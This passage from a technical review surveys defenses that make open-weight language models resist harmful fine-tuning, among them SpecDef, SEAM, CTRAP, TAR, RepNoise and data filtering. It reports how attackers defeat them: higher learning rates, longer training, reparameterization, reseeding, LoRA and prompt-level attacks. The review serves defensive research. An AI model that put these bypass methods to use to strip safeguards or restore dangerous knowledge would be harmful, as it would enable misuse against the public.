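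| TAR | 42.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

These figures come from single runs. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 20-epoch test of RepNoise, the two new runs gave 44.4 and 36.9 instead of 15.7. Booster did about as well as BECON, so the condition-number terms seem to add little against this kind of follower. Raising the learning rate had a similar effect to training for longer. At the highest rate tested, BECON's score was 54.5. Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

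BECON still allowed benign fine-tuning. After training on school mathematics, the BECON model scored 16.0%, compared with 18.2% for a model without the defense, and it classified news articles better than that model. However, it lost about four points on each of two tests of general ability.

### The same function with steeper curvature

BECON searches for suitable weights by training, while Rosati and colleagues construct them directly, using the fact that very different weights can compute the same function. For example, a model that multiplies its input by the product of two weights, $ab$, gives the same outputs with $a = b = 1$ as with $a = 1{,}000$ and $b = 0.001$. But if the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - c)^2$ for some target $c$, the curvature in $b$ is $a^2$, which rises from 1 to a million, so a gradient step of ordinary length far overshoots the minimum.

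Their method, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), does something similar to large models. It changes singular values, the factors by which a weight matrix stretches vectors in different directions. In most of the language-model experiments, SpecDef multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers by a number $\alpha$, and compensated elsewhere in the network so that the outputs stayed the same apart from rounding errors. Rosati and colleagues prove that a network's largest curvature is at least some amount proportional to the largest singular value of one of its inner matrices. In a small three-layer network, raising that singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the largest curvature from about 1.5 to 580 on average.

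Higher curvature lowers the maximum learning rate a follower can use before training diverges. SpecDef is meant to push this maximum below the lowest rate at which the model still learns, so that any rate low enough for stable training barely changes the weights. Rosati and colleagues measured that lowest useful rate in runs of at most 510 steps, so it partly reflects how long they trained.

SpecDef takes seconds to apply. Even with $\alpha$ set to one billion, scores on four tests of general ability changed by no more than one percentage point.

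### What happened when the learning rate varied

Rosati and colleagues first tested whether followers could restore dangerous knowledge of biology. They took published versions of Llama-3 models with 8 billion weights, most of them already defended by other researchers, and fine-tuned all the weights with AdamW, a variant of Adam. A follower succeeded if the model reached 60% accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A run counted as diverged if the model's perplexity doubled, where perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. The table shows the average number of steps to success for four of the ten earlier defenses, with learning rates given as multiples of the lowest one tested. ELM and RMU are unlearning methods.

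| Defense | Accuracy at release | Lowest rate | 5 times higher | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | no success in 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | no success in 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | no success in 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| SpecDef on ELM, $\alpha$ = 10,000 | 20% | diverged | diverged | diverged | diverged |

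TAR looked almost perfect at the lowest learning rate, with an accuracy of 31% after 510 steps, but it failed after about 126 steps at a rate five times higher. All ten earlier defenses failed at some learning rate, although filtering dangerous material out of the training data withstood higher rates than the others. A developer who had tested only the lowest rate would have badly overestimated several of these defenses.

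The followers in this test trained on other questions from the same collection, which may have made success easier. The undefended model also needed some training to get from 48% to 60%, so reaching the threshold takes more than recovering lost knowledge.

With SpecDef, every run diverged within about ten steps. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success for the defense because an attacker wants a working model. However, a real attacker could go back to the original download and try other settings.

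The strength of the defense mattered, and a weak version could help the attacker. In a second test, followers trained a Llama model to answer harmful requests. At the lowest learning rate, this took 293 steps without SpecDef but only 33 with $\alpha$ at 1,000, although at least one of the three runs diverged. Higher curvature also means larger gradients, which speed up training as long as the steps do not overshoot. With $\alpha$ at one million, all runs diverged within ten steps at every learning rate. A lower $\alpha$ of 10,000 was enough when the model already had TAR.

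The results were similar on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with LoRA, where followers succeeded in 193 to 580 steps without the defense and every run diverged when $\alpha$ was 10,000. The image-generation test used a version of Stable Diffusion from which other software had erased nudity. After LoRA training, a detector counted an average of 311 instances of nudity in the generated images without protection, 128 with IMMA, and none with SpecDef applied to all 48 targeted matrices. When SpecDef was applied to only five of those matrices, the count was 271.

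An obvious response to uneven curvature is an optimizer that measures or corrects for it. Rosati and colleagues tried Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon on the biology task. All Sophia runs diverged with $\alpha$ at 1,000, and all AdaHessian runs diverged at 10,000 or below. Muon did best, sometimes training faster with $\alpha$ at 1,000 than on the undefended version, but all its runs diverged at 100,000. These optimizers only approximate the curvature, so they are vulnerable when it is extreme.

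### What an informed follower can undo

All these followers trained the released model as they found it. Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed follower, who knows how the defense works, can restore fast training, though doing so increases the size of the model linearly. Under standard assumptions about the rest of the network, they also prove that changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit while leaving the outputs the same. Every defense that raises the curvature in this way, including SpecDef, is therefore open to the same response.

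The developer cannot win by choosing a larger multiplier $\alpha$, because the extra resources the follower needs grow only with the logarithm of $\alpha$. In a test on a language model with 360 million weights and SpecDef in all its layers, the follower needed a model about four times larger when $\alpha$ was 100,000 and about ten times larger when it was ten million. At ten million, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases would deter almost nobody from fine-tuning a model this small. They could matter more for a very large model, because a follower may not have several times the usual memory.

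Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* that an informed follower can detect and reverse the known defenses that rewrite the weights without changing the function, with negligible effort. The developer could try to hide such a defense by finding the weights through training, but would then have to use optimization to find weights where optimization fails. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, searching for weights that preserved the outputs but had high curvature. They used 29 settings for the strength of the penalty and three learning rates. No run found such weights, although they exist and are easy to construct by hand.

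### Protection from accidents and from attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish two purposes for this kind of defense. In what they call the safety regime, there is no adversary, and the defense only has to stop people from weakening the safeguards by accident. In the security regime, motivated attackers study the defense and adapt to it. Rosati and colleagues recommend slowing training only for the safety regime. In the security regime, it may deter people with little skill or money, but it would not stop a state that wanted help with weapons.

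SpecDef suits careless followers in one respect, because they have no reason to look for a way around it. But it blocks training on all data, including data for teaching the model to answer customers. It therefore fails the second condition in Zheng and colleagues' definition, that other tasks become no harder. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions could raise the curvature only in directions that matter for harmful data, but this would again depend on how much harmful and useful data overlap.

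Sakamoto and colleagues propose making each training step take more compute instead of making training take more steps. They measure a defense by the fewest GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) the follower needs to reach a given performance, including any failed attempts. A defense locks a model with factor $m$ if this minimum is at least $m$ times that of the original model. This definition assumes a best-responding follower, unlike a test with one fixed training recipe.

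Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces parts of the network with much deeper chains of thin layers that compute nearly the same function with a similar number of weights. A computer that only runs the network can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but in ordinary training it has to keep them to compute the gradient. The deeper chains therefore make each training step take much more memory, and also more time, whatever the curvature, so the limit that Rosati and colleagues proved does not directly apply. In experiments on Qwen3 models, the locked versions kept their original abilities, and none of the informed followers that Sakamoto and colleagues tried could make adaptation efficient again. However, a follower with enough computing power can train a new model to imitate the locked one's outputs. Benign followers also need the extra memory and time, because the lock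 does not distinguish between kinds of data.

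## Removing knowledge and tying harmful training to loss of ability

Slowing a follower down only delays its getting a model that is both harmful and capable. Some defenses try to prevent that outcome altogether. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, which leaves the follower less to recover, or let harmful training succeed but make it ruin the model's other abilities.

### Filtering the training data

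In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the first strategy by training language models from scratch on text without material related to biological weapons. Their filter first searches each document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training text, and passes the rest to a small classifier that decides which to remove. The filter needs less than 1% as much computation as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

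Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (word pieces). O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives.

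The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the blocked subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defense that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Filtering did not lower scores on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology, although a benign follower who works on viruses would find the same gaps as an adversarial one.

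O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They suspect that data would be the greater obstacle, since their simulated attacker got the training text for free, while the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. At the earlier estimate of one cent per step, 10,000 steps cost $100, whereas a good dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Filtering could therefore deter a follower even when no realistic number of extra steps would. But if the first attacker publishes the data or the retrained model, later attackers don't have to pay for the data.

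A follower can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood a follower who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Fine-tuning on well-chosen data can also get past filtering, as it did at some learning rates in the previous section's tests.

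Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They argue that a model needs precise facts to answer a question about virology, which come from a small share of documents, whereas it can pick up a willingness to be offensive almost anywhere. Teaching the filtered models false biology did not help and often raised their scores, perhaps because even false texts made them familiar with the subject.

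Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released version still solved far more tasks than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%. One likely reason is that hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had strong reasons to improve. Moonshot tested the model only as released, so these scores don't measure how much hacking ability a follower could restore by fine-tuning it.

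### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering is no use to a developer whose model has already read the dangerous material. Representation noising, or RepNoise, tries to remove what the model learned from it. The method works on the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it reads a text. In the general form that Zloczower and colleagues give for such methods, the developer minimizes

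$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on refusals and useful answers, $L_h$ is the harmful loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. In RepNoise, $R$ measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. If those activations carry no usable structure, harmful training should have little to build on.

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) retested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B with 500 harmful examples. The defense kept harmfulness low at first, but after about 400 training steps the model had learned the harmful data nearly as well as an undefended one. After the larger Gemma2-9B was trained on 500 examples, a classifier flagged 62.6% of its answers as harmful with RepNoise and 65.5% without it. Yi and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's general ability to learn, which remains after harmful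 knowledge is selectively removed.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) give a more specific explanation in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. They plotted gradients for one weight matrix in a RepNoise model. The gradients from separate batches of harmful examples pointed in scattered directions, as expected from the noise, but their sum still resembled the gradient from harmless data. A follower with enough examples would therefore average out the noise.

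### Why missing information is no guarantee

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) showed that even the complete absence of information guarantees nothing about how long recovery takes. The durability of filtering therefore can't be explained just by saying that filtering keeps the information out while later removal only hides it. The paper measures information as mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are independent. For filtering, these quantities are the weights and the harmful dataset, and for removal after training, they are the model's activations and the correct answers.

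Their counterexample has one weight. Let the input $X$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let the correct answer be $X$ itself, and let the model output $aX$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so the output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. If the developer trained only the model's other weights, on other data, $a$ also contains nothing about the harmful dataset. Both kinds of information are zero. The follower's loss is

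$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$$

whose slope at $a = 0$ is −1. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 takes $a$ to 1, and the model is perfect. It had never learned the answer, but it already had the feature from which the answer follows.

A small change to the model makes the opposite happen. Let the output be $abX$, and compare a release at $a = 0$, $b = 1$ with a release at $a = b = 0$. Both always output zero. One gradient step from the first release again gives a perfect model, but gradient descent never moves from the second because the slope is zero for both weights. Information at release therefore doesn't determine whether recovery takes one step or never happens.

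The general argument, like SpecDef, relies on the fact that very different weights can compute the same function. Replacing a model's weights with equivalent ones leaves the mutual information unchanged but can change how fast the model trains. A guarantee based only on mutual information must hold for every equivalent version of the model, so the number of training steps it guarantees can't exceed what the fastest-training version needs.

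Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned the unfiltered and strictly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* on biology questions for 293 steps. They tested each model both as released and after a rewriting that takes little compute and doesn't change the function the model computes. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the last column, which gives the median.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Steps to 60% on training questions |
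|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rewriting removed the filtered model's advantage on the training questions and about 60% of it on new ones. The remaining six-point gap is hard to interpret because the filtered model's score varied by about five points between runs. Rewriting could also make the unfiltered model look at least as resistant as the filtered one. A test on a much smaller model suggests removing an ability after training has the same problem. One rewritten copy recovered the removed ability in 25 steps instead of 280, although its outputs at release were identical.

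In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* an artifact of how the weights represent the model. That goes further than their evidence, because 293 steps is a small fraction of the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Their discussion more carefully limits the result to guarantees and leaves open the possibility that filtering is useful in practice. A guarantee would have to limit how much progress a follower can make throughout training, whatever version of the weights the follower starts from.

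### SEAM: opposed gradients

Zloczower and colleagues call the strategy of making harmful training ruin the model "self-destruction". Its most direct form is SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. It exploits the fact that a step that lowers one loss raises another if their gradients point against each other. Let $g_h$ be the gradient on harmful data and $g_u$ the gradient on useful data. SEAM minimizes, in slightly simplified form,

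$$-L_h(\theta) + \alpha L_+(\theta) + \beta \cos(g_h, g_u)$$

where $L_+$ is the loss on refusals. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they are exactly opposed, so the last term pushes them apart. Suppose both have length 1, their cosine is −0.5 and the follower's learning rate is 0.01. A harmful training step then lowers the harmful loss by about 0.01 and raises the useful loss by about 0.005. The first term in the formula raises the harmful loss before release, so that the follower has to take more of these damaging steps. The middle term keeps the model refusing and its useful abilities intact.

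Training on the cosine requires second derivatives, which Wang and colleagues estimate by computing the gradients again at slightly shifted weights:

$$Hv \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $v$ is the direction of the shift and $\epsilon$ is its size. SEAM therefore keeps curvature information that TAR's shortcut drops, though the cosine term makes training take about three times as long.

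Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on Llama-2-7B. In one experiment they trained the defense on seven kinds of harmful content, then fine-tuned the model on other kinds at learning rates that varied by up to a factor of ten. They measured harmfulness by a classifier's average rating and ability by the average score on four general tests.

| Follower's learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness / ability | SEAM: harmfulness / ability |
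|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0 / 51.6 | 3.8 / 50.9 |
| Lowest | 27.1 / 51.9 | 11.7 / 49.7 |
| 2.5 times higher | 78.5 / 50.2 | 1.5 / 47.7 |
| 4 times higher | 79.2 / 49.1 | 0.0 / 37.3 |
| 5 times higher | 79.6 / 48.8 | 0.0 / 33.7 |
| 10 times higher | 77.5 / 48.9 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

At the higher rates the model collapsed, and its ability approached guessing on some tests. In the second attack in the table, however, ability fell by only three points and harmfulness stayed at 1.5. Collapse cannot explain that result. Without the cosine term, attacks left general ability largely unaffected, so this term causes the self-destruction.

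### SDD and CTRAP

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) get a similar effect in *SDD* through the training data alone. They collected about 8,000 harmful requests in 14 categories and paired each with a good answer to an unrelated question. A request for help with bullying, for example, might be paired with a short biography of a novelist. A program replaced any answer that was too close in meaning to its request. The developer then fine-tunes the model on these pairs in the ordinary way.

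The reasoning behind SDD is that harmful training must make the model's current answers to harmful requests less likely. If those answers are fluent and informative, the model should unlearn how to write good answers in general. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a model could learn to stop giving novelists' biographies to people who ask for help with bullying and still write them for everyone else. Chen and colleagues prove only that general ability declines in a simplified model under some settings.

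Their measurements are more encouraging. After fine-tuning on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, none of the protected Llama-2-7b-chat's answers got the worst harmfulness score, compared with 50% to 80% for the original model. On a broad knowledge test where random guessing would score 25%, the protected model scored 47.0% at release, 49.1% after benign fine-tuning and 29.3% after harmful fine-tuning. But Chen and colleagues give no score for an unprotected model after the same harmful training, so it is unclear how much of the drop SDD caused. Protection was weaker on the version of Llama-2 without safety training, where 15% to 21% of answers got the worst harmfulness score.

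SDD also replaces refusals with irrelevant answers, which may puzzle users. Chen and colleagues made a variant that first refuses and then gives the irrelevant answer. It resisted harmful training about as well as the original.

CTRAP, by Yi and colleagues, uses one step of look-ahead, but it trains the simulated model to break down instead of to refuse. In each update, the developer's software

1. computes the gradient on harmful examples,
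2. takes one simulated step of size $\alpha$ along it, and
3. measures how close the resulting model is to answering ordinary conversation with nothing but the word "error".

The developer minimizes

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_h(\theta)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{collapse}}$ is low when the model gives "error" a high probability whatever came before. The released model should then behave normally but sit one harmful step away from breaking down.

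After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Gemma2-9B gave harmful answers 7.1% of the time without a defense and 2.7% with CTRAP. With 500 examples, the figures were 65.5% and 11.3%. After benign fine-tuning, the average accuracy of three models with CTRAP was within a percentage point of the undefended versions on all three tasks. One sample answer after harmful training did turn into the word "error" repeated over and over. A plot of the training runs fits the explanation less well. It shows the collapse loss rising during harmful fine-tuning, which by the definition above would mean that the model was moving away from collapse.

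Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, so their attacker chose only the data, not the learning rate or the length of training. Zloczower and colleagues' longer tests of CTRAP and SDD suggest this restriction makes a large difference.

### Is the threat credible?

In game theory, a threat is credible if the player who makes it would carry it out. A self-destructing model's threat is credible because the penalty is built into the weights, so the developer has no later decision to make. But the penalty deters a follower only if the follower cannot easily avoid or repair the damage.

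Wang and colleagues report that a model ruined by SEAM's defense is extremely hard to restore. This gives limited protection, because a follower can start again from the original download and loses only the cost of a training run. At one cent per step, the 250-step attacks in the paper's main tests cost \$2.50 each. If a share $q$ of attempts produces a model that is both harmful and capable, the follower needs $1/q$ attempts on average and spends $2.50/q$ dollars. To deter someone who values such a model at \$1,000, the developer has to keep $q$ below 0.25%, or one attempt in 400.

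That is hard to establish by testing. If attempts were random and independent, a developer would need to see about 1,200 failures in a row to be 95% confident that $q$ was that low. In practice, a follower can learn from each failure, so attempts are not random and the developer's task is even harder.

The follower's goal also matters. *Decoy Direction Optimization* defines the attacker's payoff so that lost quality reduces it only when quality falls below the level the attacker needs. Someone who wants help with one narrow task might accept a model that fails general tests, so the collapse has to destroy that ability too. Wang and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks without breaking SEAM, but they leave for future work attacks that teach one harmful task while deliberately preserving the model's capabilities. SEAM also makes the gradients oppose each other only near the released weights.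 Training moves the model away from those weights, and nothing forces the gradients to stay opposed.

A penalty in the weights could also harm benign followers, but SEAM seems to affect them little so far. After fine-tuning, its model classified movie reviews and news articles as well as the original model did, and scored 17.3% on school mathematics, compared with the original's 18.8%. Wang and colleagues also trained the SEAM model on 2,000 requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. Its general ability rose slightly, and the share of safe requests it refused fell from 16% to 8%.

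Careless followers, whose data contains some harmful material by accident, are a harder case. When a fifth of an otherwise harmless dataset was harmful, SEAM's model kept its general ability, and its harmfulness rose only to 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. The opposed gradients can explain both results. Take two gradients of length 1 with a cosine of −0.5 again. The average gradient on this dataset is $0.2g_h + 0.8g_u$, and one step along it changes the two losses by about

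$$\Delta L_u = -\eta(0.8 - 0.1) = -0.7\eta, \qquad \Delta L_h = -\eta(0.2 - 0.4) = +0.2\eta$$

The useful examples outweigh the harmful ones, so the model gets better at useful tasks and slightly worse at harmful ones. In this case, the safeguard works without the model collapsing.

A developer could set the trap to go off at a smaller share of harmful data. This would threaten more of the adversarial followers, but it would also ruin models for people who do not know their data contains harmful examples, or who need them for a harmless purpose such as training a content filter.

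## Tests with followers the defense was not built for

A defense's designers usually also choose the followers they test it on. Other researchers have since tested defenses against different followers. Some of these followers only repeat a published attack with the training examples in a different order, while others never train the model at all. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

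### The same attack run again

A number called the seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed how much the seed can matter. They tested the defended models published by the designers of RepNoise and TAR, using the designers' own attacks and software, but let the order of the examples vary over five runs.

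For RepNoise, the published results fell within the range of the new ones. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as one without the defense. Of the three attacks retested on TAR, two had failed completely in the published results, and the third had brought accuracy on biosecurity questions back to about 45%. In the new tests, the best run of each attack passed 60%, close to the original model's score. A follower can repeat a failed run, so the developer has to plan for the most successful of several runs.

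*Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced RepNoise, reports this sensitivity in an appendix. At the same learning rate, the defense withstood three passes through the harmful data with one seed but failed after a single pass with another. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar spread at a different learning rate, where RepNoise's harmful score was 9.6 in the first run and 46.2 and 42.2 in the next two, while BECON's stayed between 32.9 and 34.3. RepNoise's score was less than a third of BECON's in the first run, but their averages were almost the same.

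When Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' training code with a widely used library, the attacks succeeded more consistently, and RepNoise became as vulnerable as the undefended model. They also found mistakes in the original RepNoise tests. For example, three quarters of the test questions had already appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. Against TAR, a small change to the learning-rate schedule made an unreliable attack work every time. TAR's protection seems to depend on training becoming unstable in its first few steps, which doesn't happen under some ordinary settings.

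Averages can hide this kind of failure. TAR's designers had themselves found that LoRA fine-tuning largely broke the defense, but in the version of their paper that Qi and colleagues examined, only 2 of the 28 attacks used LoRA, and 20 were variations on one attack with the same dataset. The mean was therefore a poor guide to how the defense would perform against a follower who chose whichever attack worked best.

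Qi and colleagues also questioned whether the two defenses had removed any knowledge. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on biosecurity questions, no better than guessing. When the researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, the model got more than 45% right. A later version fixed this but was also reluctant to answer harmless biology questions.

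Further training on harmless material was a stronger test. If a model has lost some knowledge, training on text without that knowledge should not bring it back. Yet TAR's accuracy on biosecurity largely recovered after training on biology texts that its designers had classed as harmless, though some of that gain could come from learning related biology. For RepNoise, 100 examples with no harmful content were enough to restore much of the harmful behavior, but they were chosen for their effect, not sampled at random. In TAR's original tests, training on economics had barely changed the score on dangerous biology, so protection against benign followers may depend on how close their subject is to the blocked one.

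### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens when the follower changes only the length of the attack. They first sorted fifteen published defenses by what the developer minimizes and found that four templates covered them all.

| Template | What the developer minimizes | What the defense covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$ | Changes to weights or activations up to a fixed size | Vaccine, VAA |
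| Information removal | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta)$ | The model's activations on harmful text at release | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$ | A short simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | A trained link between harmful and useful behavior | SEAM, SDD |

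Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes the developer plans for, $L_c$ is the capability loss, $\theta'$ is the model after the simulated attack, and $R$ is a penalty that differs between defenses. CTRAP and TAR have opposite aims, but they share a template because both simulate an attack and then score the result.

Each template assumes a limited attacker. After release, a follower can exceed those limits, so Zloczower and colleagues predicted that the protection would wear off as training continued. PATCHER, which is not among the fifteen, fits the look-ahead template but simulates a longer attack, and the same argument applies to it.

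They tested six of the defenses: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method that belongs to the robust-basin group. They applied each one to four models with seven or eight billion weights, then fine-tuned the results with LoRA for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. They repeated this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. At 21 points in each run, a judging model called StrongREJECT rated answers to 1,000 harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how useful they were for the harmful purpose. They measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

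Harmfulness rose between release and the end of training in all 72 runs. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The rise alone is weak evidence against the defenses, because a well-defended model starts near zero and has little room to fall. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one. In most runs, harmfulness also rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as in the undefended model, so the defenses did little to delay it.

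The follower often made the model more harmful without lowering its accuracy on the general questions. On Llama-2 at the highest learning rate, the Vaccine model's harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

VAA on Zephyr was the clearest exception, with harmfulness never above 0.069 at any learning rate. But this model's accuracy at release was already only 42.5%, compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr, and it ended at 37.8% at the highest learning rate. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, but accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, so the follower ended up with a model of little use for anything. CTRAP is supposed to cause this kind of collapse, but on Zephyr harmfulness climbed from 0.028 to 0.521 while accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%, a loss of accuracy that an attacker would probably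 accept.

Each run used a single seed, which makes the ranking of individual defenses unreliable given how much RepNoise's results varied elsewhere. Still, chance is very unlikely to explain 72 results in the same direction. The tests left out RepNoise, TAR and SEAM, and used only one harmful dataset. Fine-tuning was also limited to three passes through the data, so VAA on Zephyr might fail with more training.

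### A follower who looks for the best attack

An adversarial follower can change everything at once and keep whatever works. TamperBench approximates this best response with an automatic search. Hossain and colleagues used it to try 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They then selected the most harmful result in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This limit serves the same purpose as the quality threshold in the decoy game.

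The limit on lost ability matters because, without it, the search found a version of Qwen3-8B that looked very harmful but whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with nine attacks. Two used harmless fine-tuning, six used harmful fine-tuning, and one changed the model's internal activations instead of its weights. For every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while keeping the loss of ability within the limit. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so a follower with modest hardware was at almost no disadvantage. In smaller tests with LoRA, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, and the 8-billion version reached 0.83.

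Five of the 21 were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had published. The worst attack on the undefended model reached 0.88. TAR lowered that by 0.12, the largest improvement, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the original. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The search measured each model's loss of ability from its own starting point, so an attack on the TAR model could count as a success even if it left the model far less capable than an attacked ordinary one. The 0.12 therefore understates how unattractive the attacked model would be to an attacker, but it would be unattractive mostly because the developer had damaged it before release.

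Next, they applied seven defenses themselves to three models, using the designers' recommended settings. With Booster, SDD and two others, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Some of these defenses were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried a follower limited to 64 training steps and data with 2% harmful examples. With Booster's settings tuned against this follower, the harmfulness score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The same tuned defenses did almost nothing against the stronger follower, who still reached at least 0.82 in every case. Booster can work well against the follower its designers had in mind, such as a customer of a fine-tuning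 service whose data contains a few harmful examples.

### Followers who do not train

Some followers get harmful answers from a model without training it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested such followers against TAR and SEAM on three sets of harmful requests. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defense and the requests.

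The two defenses assume that a follower has to teach the model harmful behavior. But a model trained to refuse usually has the relevant knowledge already, and making it harder to teach does not stop someone who only wants to extract that knowledge. Deterrence depends on how hard the easiest working attack is, even if fine-tuning has become much harder.

Kuo and colleagues propose ART, a defense that includes one of these attacks in the developer's training and can be added to TAR or SEAM. ART reduced the attacks' success rates by 10% to 20%. Even a 20% reduction would lower a 96% success rate to only about 77%, so ART is a first step. The decoy defense by Muhamed and colleagues has the opposite gap, since it leaves out fine-tuning.

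*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same weakness in three other models. One had a self-destructive safeguard, and another had safety built into its original training. The paper recommends that developers test a model's protection separately at the level of prompts, internal activations and weights before release, since protection at one level may not carry over to the others.

### How much harmless training weakens safeguards

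Most people who fine-tune a released model mean no harm, and many defenses were never tested on them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tests ordinary fine-tuning with five random seeds for each combination of model and data. Harmfulness increased substantially in every case, and training for more passes either raised it further or left it at the higher level. The size of the increase also varied with the seed. After four passes through the harmless Dolly data, a Llama model with one billion weights had a harmfulness score anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82.

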